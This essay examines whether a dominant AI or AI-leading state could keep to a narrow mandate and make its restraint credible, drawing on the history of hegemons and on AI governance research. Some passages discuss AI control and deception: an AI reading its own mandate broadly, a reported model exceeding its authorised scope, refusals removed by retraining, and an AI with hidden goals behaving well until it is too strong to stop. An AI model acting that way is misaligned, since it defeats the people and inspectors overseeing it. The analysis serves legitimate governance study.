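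Suppose each stored copy of an AI's mandate has a 1 per cent chance of picking up an error in a given year. If the AI keeps three copies in different places and corrects them every year by majority vote, the vote can go wrong only when at least two copies pick up errors in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, the chance that the vote can go wrong is about 1 in 100,000.

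This protects the mandate against accidents that strike one copy at a time, but not against a mistake in the original, which every copy would contain, or an attacker who can change all the copies at once. For the mandate to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the risk of losing it would have to stay at about 1 in 100,000 per century. For the same chance of lasting 300 years, which is longer than British dominance lasted, the risk could be about 3.5 per cent per century.

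The philosopher William MacAskill is more cautious in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He is not confident that anything will fix the course of the future so firmly, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ.

### Costs, technology and rivals

An AI that had disarmed everyone would escape most of the rising cost of protection that Gilpin describes, but it would still have to police its ban on weapons. Suppose policing takes 1 per cent of the world's output, output grows by 4 per cent a year, and the number of laboratories able to make a forbidden weapon doubles every five years. If each laboratory costs the same to watch, policing takes more than 4 per cent of output after 15 years and nearly 20 per cent after 30. The AI could avoid this by halving the cost of watching a laboratory every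 five years. That seems possible for a system that designs its own sensors, but nobody knows whether inspection would get cheaper as fast as weapons got easier to make.

Hegemons also decline because others catch up. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why this might not happen to a leader in AI. Suppose two economies follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If output doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as large. If instead each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5), the leader is still 1.4 times as large after 12 months, but twice as large after 18 months and nearly five times as large after 22.5.

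Forethought concludes that the leading country could end up producing more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to do so. It would have to try because growth of this kind must eventually stop. If both economies in the example hit the same limit when the leader was five times as large, the follower would catch up six months later. A head start becomes permanent only if the leader holds the follower back or takes something the follower can't get later, such as resources in space. A narrow mandate might forbid both. If it allowed the AI to hold back any potential challenger, the AI would end up policing ordinary economic growth.

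Keeping technology secret has rarely worked for long. Britain banned the export of much textile machinery until 1843, but smugglers and emigrating workers carried the designs abroad. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would fall sharply once AIs had replaced the staff of AI companies, because no human employee would know the secrets. Even so, the leader's companies would have good reason to sell their products abroad, since they could earn a lot in the short run by combining their AI with foreign workers and factories. Customers would then learn from what they bought.

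Countries that cannot catch up alone might combine. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so even a leading country needs others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that other states could preserve the balance of power by threatening war, or threatening to withhold chipmaking parts, unless the leader gave them access to its AI. They would have to act in time, and the threats could lead to war. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were not all on the same side against Germany until 1941, when it had already conquered much of Europe. Governments would have time to settle their differences if the lead grew over twenty years, but perhaps not if it became decisive in six months.

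The claim that a singleton escapes decline is therefore strongest once it has disarmed everyone else, and much weaker for a country or company that is merely ahead. *Freeing Thucydides* itself allows that other powers might negotiate or make threats before the leader's advantage became decisive, which could prevent strict hegemony.

### Will, consent and decay

The United States has recently given up functions it could easily afford. An AI with fixed goals would have no voters to grow tired of the expense. But if people can still give it orders, its policy can change when those people change, even if its programming stays the same.

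Forethought considers this problem for a group of countries that controls the first AGI. If votes depended on population, a country could gain control by creating digital citizens, software people with the right to vote. A country that started with 10 per cent of the voters and doubled its own number four times, while the others stayed the same, would have 64 per cent. Forethought therefore proposes to fix each country's share of the votes, but admits that the shares may fit the world less and less well over time. The United Nations has had this problem for decades. The five permanent members of its Security Council are the main victors of the Second World War, and India, now the world's most populous country, is not among them.

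If a singleton holds all the weapons, no ally can withdraw consent by asking its troops to leave, and governments that dislike its terms can't borrow from a rival such as China instead. But opposition can come from inside. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state could win an AI race and still fail to keep itself stable. A machine that needed few people would be safer from a coup than a government, though it might depend on many copies of itself continuing to agree.

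The economist Robin Hanson gives a more basic reason for doubt in *Will World Government Rot?*. Some systems, such as industries with many competing firms, keep improving because new members replace the ones that fail. But individual firms, legal codes and large computer programs tend to get worse with age. As programmers add features and repairs, every part of a program comes to depend on many others, and each further change becomes harder. Eventually it is usually easier to write a new program. A world government has nobody outside it to replace it. *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a short forum dialogue, goes further and suggests that an organisation without rivals declines until it is barely competent enough to survive, so that two crises at once are enough to bring it down.

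Hanson cites *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, as support. The study examined hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. But nearly all of these states had neighbours who could invade them, so the pattern does not show how a state would age without such neighbours.

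Large programs get worse mainly because people keep changing them. An AI that never changed would avoid this problem, but it would know nothing about weapons invented after it was built. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, roughly, letting an AI learn while protecting its goals, for example by keeping earlier versions to check later ones. Whether this would work for centuries is an open question. Hanson wonders whether simple systems with few connected parts would degrade less. If so, a narrow mandate should help, because an AI that only blocks certain weapons has fewer parts that can become entangled than one that also runs hospitals and sets taxes.

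In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about the opposite case, a world government that works well but has bad values. For people living under a bad singleton, decay might be the best hope of escape.

### How the mandate could grow

The pressures that weaken a hegemon also restrain it. Britain stopped boarding American ships when the United States objected, and Gilpin expects a state to stop expanding once further expansion costs more than it brings in. An AI with cheap robots and no rivals would reach that point much later, if at all. The more likely it is to keep its position, therefore, the more its restraint has to come from the mandate itself.

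A fixed goal can still require more and more activity, as it did when Britain's naval patrols led to the bombardment of Lagos and when crisis lenders took up bank supervision. Suppose the chance that somebody builds a forbidden weapon is 1 in 100 a year when the AI inspects only laboratories. Inspecting private homes as well would cut the chance to 1 in 200, and reading everyone's messages would cut it further, to 1 in 210. If the AI's only instruction is to minimize this chance, and inspection takes almost no resources, it will read the messages too, even though doing so barely reduces the risk.

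The AI's designers could tell it to stop once the risk falls below a certain level, or they could ban some methods entirely. The AI would probably be the only one able to estimate the risk, so under the first rule it would in effect decide when to stop. A ban on particular methods is easier to check, but it could prevent the AI from catching someone who hides a weapon in a private home.

The people who set the mandate might also extend it. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements would lead to wider ones, perhaps very quickly, because everyone would rather remove a danger for good than face it again later. The agreements could reach beyond weapons into culture if the parties wanted that, and the parties might not represent anyone but themselves. It also warns that leaders whose AIs were loyal to them personally could take what they liked from everyone else and make the result permanent.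 If a government controlled the AI, commercial interests could also push for wider powers, as they seem to have done in Lagos.

### When nobody may act

A mandate can also be too narrow, which is most dangerous when people stop maintaining the institutions that would otherwise have helped. Suppose a country's epidemic service costs 5 million a year. Each year there is a 4 per cent chance of an outbreak in which the service would prevent 200 million in losses, so on average it is worth 8 million a year. If officials come to believe there is an even chance that the AI would step in anyway, the service seems worth only 4 million, and they close it.

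Then a disease like Covid-19 breaks out. The AI could contain it, but its mandate doesn't allow it to. The health ministry has the authority to act but no longer has the staff. The ban may have made things worse, because the AI may have closed laboratories that could have made a vaccine, since they could also have made a virus.

In Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, the country able to help was unwilling. A dominant AI with a narrow mandate would be able to help, and perhaps willing, but its instructions would prevent it. That could be harder to fix during a crisis than reluctance, since a reluctant government can change its mind quickly.

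People who run an institution can often interpret its instructions broadly. When Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised in 2012 to save the euro, he began with "within our mandate". The bank's main task was to keep prices stable, and the treaties forbade it to finance governments. In 2014 Germany's constitutional court said that the bond-buying programme that followed probably exceeded the bank's powers, but in 2015 the European Union's highest court ruled that it did not. A stricter interpretation of the mandate might have let the euro collapse. But an AI that interpreted its own mandate as broadly as Draghi did would largely be setting its own limits, possibly with no court to overrule it.

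One remedy is to let governments authorise the AI to help in an emergency. They would have to agree in time, which the creditors of 1931 struggled to do, and each authorisation would set a precedent for the next. Another remedy is to give the mandate an expiry date. Forethought recommends that any group of countries developing the first AGI start with a temporary arrangement and renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, when the countries would know more and could ask the AI for advice. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites, which began in 1964 under interim rules that gave the American member about 61 per cent of the ownership. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 reduced American control.

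Renegotiation conflicts with the argument for permanence. Making an AI's goals unalterable protects them from corruption, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a mandate that turns out to be too narrow. Allowing a vote to widen the mandate after an epidemic makes it possible to widen it for worse reasons too.

### Will the AI keep to its mandate?

Comparing an AI's mandate with a hegemon's functions assumes that the AI tries to carry out the mandate as its designers meant it, and that it keeps understanding the task the same way as the world changes. The dominance doctrine assumes that people can build and control such a system. The history of hegemons cannot show whether they can, because nobody built Britain or the United States to perform one task. If the designers fail, the AI might pursue some other goal from the start, which would not be erosion in any sense that applies to hegemons.

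In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in its own tests that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This is very limited evidence about a future system, because the tests concerned tasks for ordinary users, and OpenAI found the fault before release and plans to look for its cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that the company finds it hard to make a model persistent without letting it exceed its permission. Developers may solve that problem long before anyone could build a singleton, or it may get harder as systems become more capable.

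## Can a dominant power make its restraint believable?

A country that needs its allies has good reasons to keep its promises to them, since they can respond to a broken promise by closing their bases or markets. As the country becomes more powerful relative to its allies, these penalties hurt it less and it can gain more by breaking its word. Suppose a leading state has promised not to attack its neighbours. It would gain 20 from an attack and lose 30 from their response, so it keeps the promise. If its power grows until it would gain 500 and lose only 5, the promise gives the neighbours little protection.

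The neighbours can foresee this, so they may attack or sabotage the leader while they still can, even if it means to limit itself. The leader therefore has to win their trust before it becomes dominant, when nobody has yet seen how it behaves with so much power.

### Why a victor might limit itself

The winner of a great war has a milder form of this problem. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) says it can dominate the weaker states, leave them to their own quarrels, or use its lead to build an order they will accept. To build such an order, it has to convince them that it won't later dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. Keohane valued institutions largely for the information they provide, but Ikenberry thinks a victor also uses them to limit its own power and to hold other states to an arrangement that suits it.

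Restraint can benefit a victor because its lead usually shrinks. For example, a victor that used its full power might gain 10 units a year from weaker states for 15 years, until they caught up. Trade and shared defence under agreed rules might bring it only 6 units a year but last for 40 years, for a total of 240 instead of 150. The weaker states could wait for the victor to decline and then demand better terms, but joining early gives them some protection from it while it is most dangerous.

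Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution, because it limits what the winner can do with a victory. A party that loses an election can accept the result if it keeps its rights and may win next time. He expects this strategy to work better when the victor's lead is large, because the victor then has more to offer and the others have more to fear. He also thinks democracies are better than other states at binding themselves.

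In 1815, after Napoleon's defeat, Britain and its allies agreed to meet regularly to discuss threats to peace. But the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia answered to no parliament, so little besides their own judgement bound them to their promises. A British proposal for the great powers to guarantee the whole settlement failed. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson wanted the members of a new League of Nations to protect each other from attack. The US Senate rejected the treaty that created the League, so the United States never joined, and a separate American promise to defend France lapsed.

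The United States had a much larger lead in 1945, and its main partners were democracies or became democracies under occupation. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry's best evidence that this order worked comes from the 1990s. The Soviet threat was gone, and the United States was further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries, yet Western Europe and Japan did not form an alliance against it.

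Three settlements are too few to show which of Ikenberry's conditions mattered most, because the leading state's power advantage was largest and its partners were most democratic in the same case, 1945.

### Do institutions bind the strong?

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book as a first step but doubted that institutions had limited American power. He argued that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". An institution that relies on a strong state's money and soldiers can help that state control weaker members but cannot turn those soldiers against it, while an independent institution has no means of stopping it. In Schweller's view, Western Europe and Japan accepted American power because they had little reason to fear it, and the institutions lasted because of that trust.

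The political scientist Robert Jervis replied in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), an exchange of letters. He accepted that an institution cannot stop a great power that has decided to break the rules, but argued that the institution may already have changed what that power wants and which tools it has. For example, chemical weapons were less attractive to Britain, Germany and the United States during the Second World War because their armies had neglected them between the wars. Jervis also thought that NATO had given West Germany enough security and status to do without nuclear weapons.

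Both of his examples concern tools that states never fully developed. If this is how restraint works, a dominant power would do better to promise not to build a weapon than not to use one. But Jervis conceded that the United States was strong and isolated enough to resist much of an institution's influence, and on that point he found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

Schweller proposed a test of whether institutions gradually change what states want. If they do, states should break the rules less often over time, even as the leading state declines. If the rules depend on the leader's power, states should break them more often as that power declines.

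### What the United States did in 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently broken with its own institutions. It has left dozens of international bodies and threatened Denmark's allies with tariffs over Greenland, and Joseph Nye (2025) pointed out that it sided with Russia in United Nations votes on Ukraine. Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat?*, observes that the new security strategy repudiated the institutions the United States had set up as channels for its hegemony. None of those institutions could stop it, which supports Schweller's argument that institutions don't bind the strong. However, his test strictly concerns a leader in clear decline, and the United States is still far ahead in finance and military power.

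It gives less support to his explanation of why other states accepted American power. If they did so because American intentions were benign, the order depended on those intentions, which an election could change.

American law has held up somewhat better than international institutions. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, and the president needs an act of Congress to leave NATO. But the administration soon imposed new tariffs under other laws. In an interview, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), Ikenberry says that a president could still hollow out NATO without leaving it.

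Ikenberry also told Maben that a collapse of the order had become more likely. A later president can offer to cooperate again, but other governments now know that voters may bring back someone who won't. He thinks Congress would have to take back control over tariffs and security before the United States could recover its credibility. In his book, he argues that democracy makes a country's promises more reliable. The last two years suggest that this effect depends on how much one elected leader can undo alone.

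### A promise made before the lead arrives

These problems would be far worse if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They are not sure that AI can provide such an advantage, but they think a rival might go to war just because it feared that AI could.

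Patell and Guest call one difficulty the power-shift problem. A state's behavior now reveals little about how it would act with far more power, and penalties that seem large now may not matter to it then. For example, a trillion-dollar fine might be trivial to a country whose AI had made it many times richer.

A second difficulty has been called the type-shift problem. A government may sincerely intend to leave its rivals alone and then lose an election, or its leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

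A simplified version of their model shows how much reassurance a rival needs. Suppose the rival would lose 20 in a preventive war and 100 if it were trampled. War is worthwhile only if the chance of being trampled is above one in five. If the rival sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States will get one, and an even chance that it would use one to trample the rival, the overall risk is one in eight, so the rival does not attack even though it hardly trusts the United States.

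Elections can use up this margin. A rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage may trust the current government completely but see a 10 per cent chance that each presidential election will produce a hostile one. The risk is 19 per cent over two elections, which is just low enough to prevent a war, but 27 per cent over three, at which point the rival attacks. A promise of restraint might therefore be enough if the rival expects to catch up within a few years, but not if it expects the American lead to last.

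### Four ways to pay for a promise

A state can easily make promises it doesn't mean, so scholars of international relations look for costly signals, actions that a state would be unlikely to take if it were bluffing. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
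| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems follow their rules | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research every year | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back by keeping its promise | AI chips held in another country | The deposit may be too small, or the leader may take it back |

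A sunk cost works badly here as a way to show good faith, though it seems the most natural one. Suppose the leader would lose 100 in a war, and dominance would be worth 500 to an aggressive government and nothing extra to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 100 to reassure its rival. An aggressive one would accept up to 600, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the leader incur it. The same is true of installment costs.

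A penalty for breaking the promise can work without revealing the leader's intentions. If the penalty is above 500, even an aggressive government does better by leaving its rival alone. But a reputation is unlikely to be worth that much. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefit from it, and other countries can do little to a state that no longer needs them.

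Congress could raise the political cost of an attack by requiring the president to consult it first. Patell and Guest warn that the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations by the armed forces lasting more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might take minutes and involve no soldiers. Covert operations would need separate rules, because a president can limit which members of Congress hear about them.

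Deposits are more promising because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips. But a dominant United States might seize them during the attack, and Patell and Guest doubt that any politically acceptable deposit would be large enough. They suggest, very speculatively, depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

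### Removing the option to attack

The leader could also make it very difficult or impossible for itself to trample its rivals. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Its AI systems might be unable to design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or they might be able to but refuse, even when their own government orders it.

A dominant power could try to make its restraint believable by having respect for sovereignty written into its AI systems' model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want the systems to behave. At a minimum, this would repeat a promise the United States has already made in the UN Charter. In the strongest version, every American AI system would refuse to help attack another country's independence, but developers cannot yet make their systems refuse requests that reliably. Recent American behaviour would also make the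 promise harder to believe. In 2026 the United States seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an act that The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* calls a kidnapping.

Active shields would put similar limits on weapons, allowing them to fire only if they detected an enemy attack. Their owner could not use them to strike first. This would reassure rivals only if active shields made up a large share of the country's arsenal and the rivals were sure that it was not building ordinary weapons in secret. Either side might also try to fake or hide signs of an attack. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile if it enters a certain country's airspace, would be harder to cheat because the missile would only have to determine its own location.

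A leader could instead give its rivals missile defences of their own. President Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned defences with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, pointing out that the United States would not even sell his country milking machines. A rival might also suspect that a system designed by the leader had a hidden weakness.

Patell and Guest's third speculative mechanism would automatically lock or destroy some of the leader's assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres, if the leader struck first. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint about serious violations would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this rule against Iran in 2025. But the United States had abandoned the agreement in 2018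 without a comparable penalty, so the automatic punishment worked only against the weaker side.

Even less ambitious measures can backfire. New rules for secret weapons programmes might reassure a rival, but they might also convince it that powerful AI weapons are on the way. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might work if the rival is uncertain about American abilities and aims. If the rival is confident that the United States will become dominant and wants to trample it, they expect that reassurance would be very hard and might require technical breakthroughs.

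### Would rivals attack first?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who wants the United States to race towards superintelligence should expect its rivals to consider attacking. The usual argument for racing assumes that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. The United States could avoid the danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, it could hide a huge project, or its rivals thought they could still win the race.

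Katzke and Futerman think the rival might begin with cyberattacks or conventional missile strikes on data centres and chip factories, rather than an all-out nuclear attack, hoping to delay the project without starting a larger war. They worry that these milder options make an attack more likely. The rival would have to attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards it could no longer defend itself.

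In one account, the AI race between two countries is a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it knew the other would too. Suppose each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 3, since it risks war and losing control of its AI, and the country it leaves behind gets 1. Each country then does better by holding back if the chance that the other will too is above one half. Reliable inspections could therefore be enough to keep both from racing, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that Keohane used, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do.

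In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one country dominance. They hope the threat will deter countries from pursuing such projects, somewhat as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. This would preserve a balance of power, so nobody would have to trust a dominant state. But the threat deters only if rivals can tell which projects to sabotage, and a mistaken or excessive attack could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

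*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article by Zachary Burdette and three co-authors, disputes that conflict is likely. The history of nuclear weapons gives this view some support. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, although only the United States had the bomb and some Americans called for an attack. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and decided against it. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States could if attacked.

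These cases are an imperfect guide, because a country with its own nuclear weapons can survive a rival's getting the bomb, whereas a decisive advantage in AI would make those weapons useless. But a government would have to be very confident of this before attacking a nuclear power. Sabotage seems more likely than open war. Around 2010 a computer virus called Stuxnet, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war, though it didn't stop the programme for long.

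### Could others check an AI's mandate?

Nobody can inspect a president's intentions, let alone those of the next president. An AI's mandate might be easier to check because it is part of a machine. Inspectors could run a copy of the AI through thousands of simulated crises and see what it does. They could also compute a short code, or fingerprint, from the AI's file and later check that the file still gives the same code. If it did, and they could trust the hardware that computed it, they would know that nobody had altered the AI since they tested it.

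They would have to check much more than one file for this to be better than a promise. The table draws on the difficulties Patell and Guest describe.

| What to inspect | Question for inspectors | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's behaviour | Does it refuse to exceed its mandate, even if its owner orders it to? | Tests cannot cover every situation |
| The copy in use | Is it the one the inspectors tested? | More training can cheaply remove an AI's refusals |
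| Other computers | Does the owner have a second AI without the limits? | Inspectors may have to track chips across the whole country |
| Its inventions | Has it helped to design weapons that people can use without it? | Ordinary research can also lead to weapons |
| Its successors | Will it help build an AI without the same limits? | Every new version needs the same guarantee |

Passing tests is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. If an AI breaks its mandate in none of 3,000 test cases, inspectors can be about 95 per cent confident that it would break it in fewer than one in a thousand similar cases. But the most important case, in which a government orders an attack and could win, may not resemble any of the tests.

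Finding a second AI may be even harder than finding Iraq's secret nuclear sites, because companies use the same kinds of chips for ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detection because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy.

Inspections could also give away the leader's secrets. If Chinese inspectors could study an American AI closely enough to be sure of its mandate, they might learn how to build one, which would reassure China only by ending the American lead. The inspectors might instead see only the results of agreed tests, but they would then have to trust the equipment that ran them.

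A guarantee that every later version will keep the mandate would reassure a rival but also make mistakes in the mandate harder to correct. Patell and Guest warn that people could use the same method to lock in bad goals.

The purpose of inspection also changes once the AI is dominant. If inspectors found a breach while other countries still had armies, those countries could threaten to act. After a minimal singleton had disarmed them, inspectors could still report a breach but might have no way to correct it. Most of the checking would therefore have to happen while the AI was still weak enough to stop. But an AI that secretly had other goals, like an aggressive government, would have reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop.
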